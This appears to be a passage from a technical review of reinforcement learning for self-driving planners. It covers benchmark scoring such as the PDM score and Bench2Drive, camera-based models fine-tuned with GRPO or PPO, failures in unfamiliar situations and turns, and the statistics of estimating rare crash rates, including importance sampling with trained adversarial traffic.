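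With 1 billion extra training steps, the average score over all eight kinds of traffic rose from 58.5 to 66.6 on the interactive scenes and from 66.8 to 75.9 on the random ones. An adapted version of the human-data method, added at the same late stage, scored 58.7 and 69.9, respectively. Cornelisse and colleagues apply the method from the start of training, so this isn't a full test of it.

Most of CounterPlay's gain comes from less hesitation. It fixed 46% of the interactive tests in which the original policy had run out of time, while the same amount of ordinary self-play fixed 5%. The effect on crashes depends on the style setting:

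| Style setting, Interactive1k | Original policy: score | Original policy: at-fault | More self-play: score | More self-play: at-fault | CounterPlay: score | CounterPlay: at-fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 3.8% | 58.7 | 2.2% | 66.6 | 2.6% |
| Halfway | 64.2 | 4.0% | 64.7 | 2.8% | 73.6 | 1.8% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.4% | 69.5 | 3.1% | 73.6 | 1.9% |

In the normal style, more self-play led to slightly fewer crashes than CounterPlay, but in the bolder styles CounterPlay was both safer and more successful. The original policy could also gain 11 points by switching to the aggressive style, though it also crashed more, which again shows how strongly this benchmark rewards bold driving.

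CounterPlay narrows the gap between kinds of traffic but does not close it. In the normal style, the policy scores 73.5 among PPO cars and 59.7 among IDM cars, a difference of 14 points, down from 18. In four of the eight kinds of traffic, the original policy controls the other vehicles, so the averages include a lot of familiar traffic.

### Missing signals, and pedestrians who can't react

BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't test whether a planner obeys them. PufferDrive's developers planned to add traffic lights in the next version, and the Tartu team had to add its own.

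Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths in all eight kinds of traffic, so BehaviorBench doesn't test whether a planner has overfitted to one kind of pedestrian behaviour. It also counts any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the tested car's fault.

As with replayed vehicles, this can be too harsh or too lenient. Suppose a pedestrian crossed in the recording because the human driver had stopped for her. In the test she steps out at the same moment, even if the planner's car is two metres away and she would have seen it coming. If she instead waited in the recording for the human driver to pass, she also waits in the test, and a planner that never gives way isn't penalised. Pedestrians don't react to the planner's car by hesitating at the kerb, jumping back, or starting to cross when it slows down. Cyclists don't wobble or brake when a car passes closely, and the score doesn't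 include passing distance.

In the Tartu tests, the policy had few collisions in CARLA but often failed to stop for pedestrians at crossings. Its reward included nothing for giving way to them, and it had to infer which objects were people from their size and speed. Sisask suggests a penalty for driving past someone waiting to cross.

The severity measure in the human-data study has a similar blind spot. It records the change in the car's own speed, which is small when the car hits something light. With the paper's formula and its assumed weights of 1,500 kg for a car and 75 kg for a pedestrian, a car that hits a standing pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h) changes speed by

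$$\frac{75}{1500+75} \times 1.1 \times 10 \approx 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

The measure would rank this crash, which could kill the pedestrian, below a gentle bump between two cars.

Policies trained by self-play can also control pedestrians and cyclists. SPACeR raised their realism score from 0.648 to 0.729, so a future benchmark could include pedestrians who respond to the car. But Chang and colleagues point out that the score was designed for vehicles and doesn't check whether pedestrians stay on the pavement or use crossings.

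## Camera-based driving models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

CaRL, Gigaflow and the planners in BehaviorBench receive the exact positions of other road users, but a car on a real road has to estimate them from its sensors. Many research teams therefore train a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. This network is often a *vision-language-action model*, which starts from a general model that can already interpret images and text.

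Training such a large network by trial and error from the start would take too much computation, according to *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The common method in 2025 and 2026 is therefore to train the model to imitate recorded driving, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, using a score computed by a program as the reward. Alternatively, a camera-based network can copy a privileged teacher trained by self-play, as in the HUGSIM experiment described earlier.

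### NAVSIM and the PDM score

The reward often comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from part of the nuPlan recordings. The model receives sensor data from one recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A program then simulates the car following that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new sensor data during the simulation and can't change its plan. NAVSIM's second version has the model plan a second time, using images prepared in advance that show the view from near where the human driver was four seconds later.

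The PDM score takes its name from the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score:

$$100 \times N \cdot D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2K}{12}$$

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | At-fault collisions | 0 after hitting a road user, 0.5 after hitting a fixed object, otherwise 1 |
| $D$ | Staying on the road | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
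| $P$ | Progress | Distance covered as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover |
| $T$ | Time to collision | 0 if it falls below about 1 second, otherwise 1 |
| $K$ | Comfort | 1 if acceleration and turning stay within set limits, otherwise 0 |

Suppose a model proposes four comfortable paths that all stay on the road:

| Path | Progress | What happens | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | No danger | 91.7 |
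| B | 100% | Comes within 0.8 seconds of a collision | 58.3 |
| C | 100% | Hits another car | 0 |
| D | 50% | No danger | 79.2 |

Path A, for example, scores 100 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 91.7.

### One update, step by step

A popular algorithm for the second stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. PPO compares the result of an action with the prediction of a value function. GRPO compares it with the results of other attempts from the same starting point, so it needs no value function. One update works as follows:

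1. The model sees the images from one recorded moment and draws several paths at random from those it considers plausible, such as A to D.
2. The scoring program computes the reward $r_i$ for each path.
3. The algorithm works out each path's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. It adjusts the network to make paths with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within the same kind of limit that PPO uses.

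The four example scores average 57.3, with a standard deviation of 35.2. The advantages are 0.98 for A, 0.03 for B, −1.63 for C and 0.62 for D. Path B nearly caused a collision, but the update still makes it very slightly more likely because path C scored worse. If path C had scored as well as A, path B's advantage would have been −1.61. When all the paths score the same, even if they all crash, the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing.

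### When the reward is also the test result

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with extra training on corrected versions of the model's own failures. Driving rewards often let progress outweigh safety, but this one always ranks a safe path above an unsafe one and gives credit for progress only to safe paths. The model's PDM score rose from 87.7 to 91.7. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 94.6 for the recorded human drives.

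The test uses moments that the model didn't see in training, so a higher score shows more than memorisation. But if the reward includes the test's formula, a model can also gain by exploiting the formula's weights. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and gave enough detail to see where such gains come from. In the table, "extra terms" means added rewards for following the navigation command and obeying traffic rules.

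| Model | Reward for fine-tuning | Collision term | Time-to-collision term | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None (imitation only) | 97.5 | 93.0 | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| 2B | PDM score | 96.9 | 91.5 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| 2B | PDM score and extra terms | 97.4 | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| 8B | None (imitation only) | 98.3 | 94.8 | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| 8B | PDM score | 97.9 | 93.6 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
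| 8B | PDM score and extra terms | 98.1 | 94.1 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

With the PDM score as the reward, both models scored higher overall but slightly worse on collisions and time to collision. The gains came from making more progress and leaving the road less often. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs. Still, a reader who saw only the overall score rise from 85.6 to 87.9 would probably assume the model had become better at avoiding collisions.

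A car can also get a high PDM score after driving straight on at a fork where its route bears right. In the first version, running a red light doesn't lower the score unless it leads to a collision or a near miss. The extra terms are meant to account for these errors, and they recovered part of the lost safety but slightly reduced progress.

Computing a PDM score requires the true positions of everything around the car, which most recordings lack. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model with 1 billion parameters to estimate the score from the front camera image and the planned path. Fine-tuning on these estimates raised the PDM score less, to 82.2 and 86.8, but did not lower the collision term. The estimates were often wrong. On 5,000 test samples, the model judged collisions correctly in 80.6% of cases and departures from the road in 81.2%. Using it to choose among four paths from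 another driving model raised the PDM score by 0.2 points, while perfect choices would have raised it by 2.7.

### Bench2Drive

A test with a different scoring method can show whether such gains depend on the scoring formula. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA and has 220 routes of about 150 m, five for each of 44 situations, such as a car cutting in or a door opening. Jia and colleagues kept the routes short to limit how much penalties can compound in the driving score.

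Bench2Drive reports the average driving score and the *success rate*, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without a collision or any other infraction. Its official training data comes from Think2Drive, a privileged planner trained with reinforcement learning, so models that imitate this data are copying that planner's policy.

Published driving scores for the same model can differ between papers. In the original paper, the camera-free AD-MLP scores 9.1 and the camera-based TCP-traj scores 36.8. Later papers list 18.1 for AD-MLP and 59.9 for TCP-traj, so it is safest to compare scores from the same paper.

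Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Bench2Drive's data by imitation and then fine-tuned it with three different rewards:

| Reward for fine-tuning | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Estimated PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Computed PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Computed PDM score and extra terms | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

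This is better evidence than a higher PDM score, because the reward and the test use different formulas and the car's mistakes affect the rest of its drive. The estimated score also worked in CARLA, although the model that produces it had learned to judge paths only from nuPlan recordings. But the best version still failed almost three routes in four, and its comfort score fell by 73%. The PDM score includes comfort, but that term is nearly always 1 on NAVSIM, so it does little to encourage smooth driving.

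### CLEAR's fine-tuning in closed loop

CLEAR, which researchers at Qualcomm presented in July 2026, learns from whole drives in CARLA instead of single recorded moments. A model trained on 3.1 million samples of expert driving first proposes a path and a speed. A small added network then shifts the path sideways at four points and changes the speed, within fixed limits. PPO trains this network with the same reward as CaRL, which is progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

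Fine-tuning leaves the image-processing and language parts of the model frozen, so it can improve how the car reacts to what the model already detects, but it can't help the model detect objects it misses.

Shi and colleagues ran 64 simulators on 32 older graphics processors and the driving model on eight newer ones. Training on 100 million samples took about six days. They then tested CLEAR on the much longer routes of longest6 v2:

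| Model | Driving score | Success rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4.6 | 0% | 8.8% |
| ORION | 11.1 | 0% | 16.0% |
| CLEAR's model before fine-tuning | 18.4 | 0% | 21.2% |
| CLEAR | 39.9 | 25% | 47.2% |

Every model trained only by imitation failed all 36 routes, while CLEAR succeeded on nine. Its driving score depended heavily on the amount of training. With 10 million samples and small batches, the score was 12.7, lower than before fine-tuning. CLEAR also scored well below CaRL, which reached 64 using exact positions and three times as many training steps.

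On Bench2Drive, the gain was much smaller. The fairest comparison is with SimLingo, a similar model that learned by imitation, and a version of CLEAR with the same language model:

| | SimLingo | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Success rate | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Merging | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
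| Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |

CLEAR and SimLingo differ in overall success by about two routes out of 220. CLEAR was better at overtaking but worse at emergency braking and at situations with signs and signals. Its average over the five skills is higher than SimLingo's partly because every skill counts equally, even though, judging by the list of situations, only ten routes test giving way and 90 test traffic signs.

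If CLEAR handled 68% of hazards cleanly, as on Bench2Drive, it would get through ten in a row roughly 2% of the time. To do so in 25% of attempts, it would need to handle about 87% of them cleanly. This rough calculation implies that CLEAR probably copes much better with the seven types of hazard in longest6 v2 than with the 44 situations in Bench2Drive. One likely reason is that its fine-tuning routes came from CaRL's training system, whose developers also created longest6 v2.

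### RAD-2 and scenes rebuilt from recordings

CARLA's images look like those of a video game. To get more realistic images, some teams rebuild recorded scenes in three dimensions, often with *3D Gaussian splatting*. This method represents a scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded photographs. The simulator can then draw the scene from wherever the tested car goes.

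In *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a simulator and a faster one called BEV-Warp. BEV-Warp takes the map-like overhead view that the network computed from the recorded images, and shifts and rotates it to match the car's new position, without drawing new images.

RAD-2 first learned from about 50,000 hours of human driving. It has a generator, which proposes 32 possible paths, and a discriminator, which scores them and picks the best. Its training in BEV-Warp works like this:

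1. The car drives the same 10-to-20-second clip several times and keeps to each chosen path for a short while, so that the result reflects that choice.
2. For safety, the reward depends on the lowest time to collision during the drive, so a single dangerous moment determines it.
3. For efficiency, the reward is highest if the car covers 105% to 110% of a reference distance from the human drive.
4. The discriminator learns from groups of four drives, with a version of GRPO.
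5. The generator learns from corrected paths. If a collision was close, the corrected path follows the same line more slowly. If the car was falling behind and the road was clear, it goes faster.

The safety test counts all collisions and, separately, those caused by the tested car's own decisions. It also reports the share of clips in which time to collision never fell below 1 second, and the same share for 2 seconds. A clip in which time to collision falls to a minimum of 0.7 seconds without contact fails both checks but does not count as a collision.

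| | BEV-Warp: before | BEV-Warp: RAD-2 | Gaussian splatting: ResAD | Gaussian splatting: RAD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a collision | 53.3% | 23.4% | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Clips with an at-fault collision | 26.4% | 9.2% | 28.8% | 7.8% |
| Always above 1 second | 41.8% | 73.0% | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Always above 2 seconds | 28.1% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 64.4% |

"Before" refers to the generator trained only by imitation, and the generator's design follows a planner called ResAD. The improvement is large and appears in both simulators. Reinforcement learning also made RAD-2 more efficient, but only when the system included the discriminator. Fine-tuning the generator alone reduced the collision rate to 28.7%, but it also reduced the share of efficiency clips in which the car covered the full distance from 51.6% to 39.1%. Training both parts raised that share to 73.6%.

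RAD-2's lead over the best rival, Senna-2, is less clear. Senna-2 had collisions in 26.9% of the 256 Gaussian splatting clips and at-fault collisions in 7.7%. RAD-2 had about five fewer collisions and the same number of at-fault collisions.

The collision rate of nearly one in four comes from clips selected for difficulty, not from ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues ran the generator, trained only by imitation at that stage, on 50,000 recorded clips and kept those where it failed. This selection could exaggerate the improvement, because some of the failures happened by chance and wouldn't recur. But selection can't explain most of the improvement, since three other planners did at least as badly on the BEV-Warp clips.

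### Image quality and replayed traffic

A rebuilt scene looks best near the recorded route. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, found missing areas and misshapen vehicles when they moved the camera or a car to positions that the recording had covered poorly. They repaired the images with another network but still had to inspect them by eye. In the repaired scenes, a planner called SparseDrive detected 99.5% of inserted vehicles 5 to 15 m away but only 71.8% at 25 to 35 m, where a vehicle fills fewer pixels. A collision in such a test may be caused by the planner's perception or by poor image quality.

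BEV-Warp avoids faulty images but, like nuPlan, leaves out road users that were hidden from the recording car.

The other vehicles in these scenes usually repeat their recorded movements. In RAD-2's BEV-Warp results, 61% of the remaining collisions were not the tested car's fault. According to *LaWanle*, cautious planners are often hit from behind in AlpaSim, a reconstructed-scene simulator from Nvidia, because the vehicles following them don't react. This matters even more in training, because RAD-2's safety reward counts any likely contact, regardless of fault, and so may teach the car not to brake when the human driver kept going.

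HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to its scenes, including some that deliberately steer into the tested car. The recorded human drives score 0.88 out of 1 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a recorded car can't swerve to avoid them. A low HUGSIM score may therefore reflect a failure to avoid deliberate collisions more than poor everyday driving.

### Fail2Drive and unfamiliar situations

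Most CARLA benchmarks test models on the same kinds of situations they were trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes to test how models handle new situations. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian, so a lower score on that route must come from the new element.

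The seven learned models tested had, on average, a 22.8% lower success rate on the changed routes. The largest drops came when the car had to do something unusual, such as wait at a completely blocked road. The next table shows some of the worst cases, with a score that combines driving score and success rate.

| Change | Model | Familiar version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | The four best models | About 100 | 0 |
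| Roadworks without cones | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Pedestrians walking along the lane | SimLingo | 98.5 | 19.7 |

Better sensors don't solve this problem. PlanT 2.0, a privileged planner, received the exact position of everything at the roadworks, and TransFuser++ hit some obstacles that its lidar clearly showed. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to react to familiar objects, such as cones, instead of checking whether the road ahead was free. The models did well when they could safely ignore the new object, such as a crowd standing on the pavement, and fairly well when they only had to slow down.

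A rule-based planner succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, but its developers had written rules for those routes. The result therefore shows that the routes can be completed, but doesn't measure how a rule-based planner would handle situations its developers hadn't anticipated.

*Fail2Drive* describes none of the seven models as fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. CLEAR's results table lists one of them, ORION, as a mix of imitation and reinforcement learning, although the paper's text counts it among the imitation models. Gerstenecker and colleagues cite the strong claims made for Gigaflow and CaRL as a reason for building the benchmark, but they tested neither. Whether reinforcement learning reduces this weakness therefore remains open.

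Newer models still do worse on changed routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that BevAD, a camera-based model, succeeded on 83.3% of the familiar routes and 68.7% of the changed ones. The paper's remedy leaves the driving model unchanged and adds a separate object detector, fixed rules that can reject a path, and a language model that looks for an alternative. This prevented most collisions with pedestrians and animals, but in some cases the car then stopped and found no way to continue.

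### LaWanle and simple turns

In November 2026, researchers at Southeast University in China and the carmaker Chery published LaWanle, a test of whether a model can make an ordinary right-angle turn at a junction. Its 269 turns come from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators with scenes rebuilt from recordings. A turn fails if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, gets stuck or never reaches the junction. The rules are lenient enough that a car can run a red light and still pass.

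| Model | PDM score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |

Two of these models, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, have links to reinforcement learning. *LaWanle* describes AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, a model from the same series as Alpamayo 1.5, as fine-tuned with rule-based scores of their planned paths. Neither AutoVLA nor Alpamayo 1.5 stands out overall. Alpamayo 1.5 did best on AlpaSim, but its developers also work with that simulator, and models generally did best on the benchmark their developers had used. The study didn't test any model both before and after fine-tuning, so it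 can't show whether reinforcement learning helped or harmed turning.

The PDM score is a poor measure of how well a model turns. On NAVSIM's own turns, the four models with scores in NAVSIM's second version produced plans that succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases. In about half of these samples the car is already turning at the start, so the model only has to continue the turn. When the turn hasn't begun, a plan can go almost straight and still be on the road after four seconds. In one example, such a plan scored 0.95 out of 1 although the human driver had turned right.

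The failures begin with small errors in direction. The researchers reran turns that a model had passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Rotating it in the more harmful direction made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. The researchers also reran failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's error in direction, typically less than 2 degrees. This turned 36 of 71 failures into passes, while corrections of the same size in a random direction did so for three.

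NAVSIM can't reveal this weakness because each plan it tests starts at or near a place the human driver reached. Fine-tuning on the PDM score at recorded moments has the same limitation, since the model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

*LaWanle* tested a remedy on openpilot's lane-keeping model, which initially passed 19% of AlpaSim's turns, by training 5% of its parameters. Training on recordings of human driving raised the pass rate to 51%. Then letting the model drive in the simulator and teaching it how to get back on course from wherever it ended up raised the rate to 76%. The rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, neither of which was used in training. The method is imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, but CLEAR and RAD-2, which were not tested, also learn from places the car reached by its own driving.

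### CriticalScenes and collision courses

Recorded driving contains few near-crashes, so a model trained to imitate it learns little about avoiding a crash. Theocharous and colleagues created near-crashes by altering ordinary recorded scenes to put one of the vehicles on a collision course. They then computed a path on which the tested car brakes or swerves in time, and fine-tuned two planners to imitate these paths, using 100 generated scenes and 100 ordinary ones.

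The final test used NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator that puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the car's way. Each planner drove 2,000 times.

| | SparseDrive: before | SparseDrive: after | UniAD: before | UniAD: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 56.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 69.0% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Crossing vehicle | 32.8% | 14.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
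| All collisions | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive crashed about half as often after the extra training, while UniAD hardly improved. The pattern was reversed in an open-loop test on 20 other generated scenes, where UniAD's average distance from the reference path after three seconds fell from 16.8 to 2.0 m and SparseDrive's rose from 2.0 to 2.4 m.

SparseDrive's result may somewhat overstate how well it drives. The model drove best after the second of five rounds of training and then got worse, and Theocharous and colleagues report the second-round version. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test in the paper, so they apparently chose that version using the same test that they report. All the threats in the test are vehicles, so the result doesn't show how the model responds to pedestrians or cyclists.

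Neither planner was trained with reinforcement learning in this study. A related project, World Engine, uses rebuilt scenes for reinforcement learning, but it starts from risky moments already in the recordings.

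## Estimating rare crashes: how much driving a test needs

The best version of the 2018 lorry policy drove 1,000 test episodes, at most 800 km in all, without a crash. But a policy that crashes once every 8,000 km on average would have about a 90% chance of driving 800 km without a crash. Ruling out even that crash rate would take much more driving, and showing that the policy crashes no more often than human drivers would take more still.

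### The 3/n rule

If a car crashes at an average rate of $\lambda$ per km, and each crash is independent of the others, its chance of driving $n$ km without a crash is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. At any higher crash rate, the test would finish without a crash less than 5% of the time. For the lorry policy, the bound is 3/800, or one crash every 267 km.

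Drivers in the United States average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more often than that, testers need about 2.5 million km without a crash. If the car crashes once in n km, the upper bound on its crash rate rises to 4.74/n per km, so testers need 3.9 million km.

A car exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 2.5 million km without a crash. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would have to average only one crash per 11 million km, which would make it 13 times as safe as the average driver.

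The rule also assumes that the crash rate stays the same throughout the test. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption. If engineers update the planner after 2 million km, those kilometres are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the old version.

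### RAND's estimate for deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they match the safety record of US drivers. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table converts the results to kilometres.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
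|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 440 million km | 6.3 million km | 2.5 million km |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 14 billion km | 200 million km | 82 million km |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 18 billion km | 260 million km | 105 million km |

If the cars really are 20% safer, a test of the length in the last row has an 80% chance of detecting it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years to cover the 440 million km and about 500 years to cover the 18 billion km. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

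A fast simulator can cover the distance needed. Gigaflow costs less than $5 per million km, so 440 million km would cost less than $2,200. But the result would bound the crash rate only in Gigaflow's simulated traffic.

### How much driving the benchmarks contain

The public benchmarks cover far less driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that each nuPlan or Waymax scene covers less than 100 m, which puts an upper limit on the total distance driven in each of those two tests.

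| Benchmark | Size | Total distance | Upper bound after a test with no crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes of about 150 m | About 33 km | One crash per 11 km |
| longest6 v2 | 36 routes of 1 to 2 km | 36 to 72 km | One crash per 12 to 24 km |
| Val14 | 1,118 scenes | Under 112 km | One crash per 37 km at best |
| Gigaflow's Waymax test | 44,097 scenes | Under 4,410 km | One crash per 1,470 km at best |

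Even the largest of these tests covers less than 0.2% of the 2.5 million km needed to show that a planner matches the human crash rate. Rerunning the same scenes adds distance but no new situations.

The table also treats the scenes as a random sample of ordinary driving, which they are not. Jia and colleagues gave every situation in Bench2Drive the same number of routes, however common it is on real roads. Jaeger and colleagues filled longest6 v2 with staged hazards, and Val14's scenes are also selected by type.

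A planner that survives so many hazards might be expected to find ordinary roads easy. To turn its results into a road crash rate, however, testers would need the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for the chance $\theta$ of a crash in a randomly chosen scene:

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, O_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the chance of a crash in situations of type $i$, and $O_i$ is the share of real driving scenes that belong to that type. The benchmarks do not provide $O_i$, and they measure $\theta_i$ very roughly. If a planner completes all five Bench2Drive routes for one situation, its chance of crashing there could be as high as 45%, because a planner with that crash rate would complete all five about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). If that situation comes up once every 10,000 km, it alone could cause a crash about every 22,000 km. Situations that the benchmark leaves out could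 add more crashes, and the benchmark puts no limit on how many.

### Importance sampling

Testers can save distance by making dangerous events more common than they are in real traffic and then correcting the result for the change. This method is called *importance sampling*. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a sequence of events $x$ in natural traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate from $n$ tests is

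$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio $P/q$ is the weight of the crash. If the altered traffic makes an event 100 times as common, each crash that follows from it counts as a hundredth of a crash.

Take a planner that crashes only when another car cuts in sharply, and then only 10% of the time. In natural traffic a sharp cut-in happens in one test out of 10,000, so the true crash rate is one in 100,000. The testers change the traffic so that half of all tests include a sharp cut-in. In 1,000 tests, they see about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

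$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001$$

which is the true rate of one in 100,000. In natural traffic, it would take about 5 million tests to see 50 crashes.

The method only works if the altered traffic can produce every kind of crash that natural traffic can, and in practice it must produce each kind often enough to appear in the tests. Suppose the planner has a second weakness that causes as many crashes as the first, but the testers don't know about it and leave the situations that trigger it at their natural frequency. The true crash rate is then two in 100,000, but 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss the second weakness and give an estimate of one in 100,000. The estimate would still look precise because it would be based on 50 similar crashes.

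### Reinforcement learning for the surrounding traffic

A real traffic scene involves many vehicles and hundreds of time steps, so nobody can work out by hand which events to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a policy with PPO to make that choice. The policy controls the traffic and leaves the car under test unchanged.

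The natural traffic comes from models fitted to large recordings of human driving in Michigan. They run in SUMO, whose own driver models Feng's team replaced because their designers had made them free of crashes. Ten times a second, the test works as follows:

1. A formula estimates how likely each surrounding vehicle is to cause a crash within about a second, and picks the most dangerous vehicle and manoeuvre.
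2. The policy sets the probability that this vehicle carries out that manoeuvre.
3. The vehicle's other possible manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, and all other vehicles drive naturally.
4. The simulator records the ratio between the natural and the altered probability of what happened. The weight of the whole test is the product of these ratios.

Because the ratios multiply, needless aggression can make the estimate unreliable. If the policy gives a rare manoeuvre a probability of 50% and the vehicle doesn't carry it out, the weight roughly doubles. After ten such moments it is about 1,000 times as large, and a crash that follows can dominate the estimate. The policy therefore has to leave the traffic's normal behaviour unchanged except at the few moments that matter.

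The reward reflects this. A test without a crash earns zero, and a test with a crash earns

$$r = -\,W_{\pi}\,W_{b}$$

where $W_\pi$ is the weight of the crash under the policy in training and $W_b$ is its weight under a second, fixed policy that collects the training data. Maximising this reward minimises the random error of the estimated crash rate. The traffic policy does not earn points for causing crashes. It loses fewer points when it makes the events that lead to crashes common, so that each crash has a small weight.

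In an earlier design, the traffic policy collected its own training data, and it could avoid penalties by steering away from crashes that were hard to estimate. As a result, the test underestimated the crash rate. With the fixed policy, which tries the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, this was no longer possible, and the estimate matched the crash rate in natural traffic.

### Removing uninformative moments

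Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because almost every moment of driving is harmless. If the nearest vehicle is 100 m away, nothing it does in the next second affects the chance of a crash, but the algorithm still learns from that vehicle's action, which adds noise to the training.

Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if the expected result is the same whatever the surrounding vehicles do. Their method, *dense deep reinforcement learning*, deletes those states from the training data and joins the remaining ones. If a car cuts in at second 3 and another hits the tested car at second 6, the training data might contain only those two moments, so the result of the crash passes directly back to the cut-in. They proved that deleting uncritical states leaves the average direction of each policy update unchanged and never increases its random variation. If 1% of the states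 are critical, and critical and uncritical states are equally noisy, which is plausible early in training, the variation falls to about 1% of its former size.

In one comparison, this removed 80.5% of the episodes and 99.3% of all time steps. PPO learned to cause crashes from the reduced data but learned nothing from the full data.

### Results in simulation and on test tracks

In each test of the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 m on a two-lane motorway. Feng's team ran 234 million of these tests in natural traffic and found a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, or one crash every 2.5 million km. In the trained traffic, the car crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of tests, or once every 125 km. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the experiment's precision, as did the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact.

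The next table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Experiment | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
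| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400 m motorway, the trained traffic made crashes 20,000 times as common but the test only 2,100 times as fast. At the rates above, 190 million tests in natural traffic contain about 30 crashes, and 91,000 in trained traffic contain about 290. The estimate needs more crashes from trained traffic because those crashes have unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted crashes contribute much of the total.

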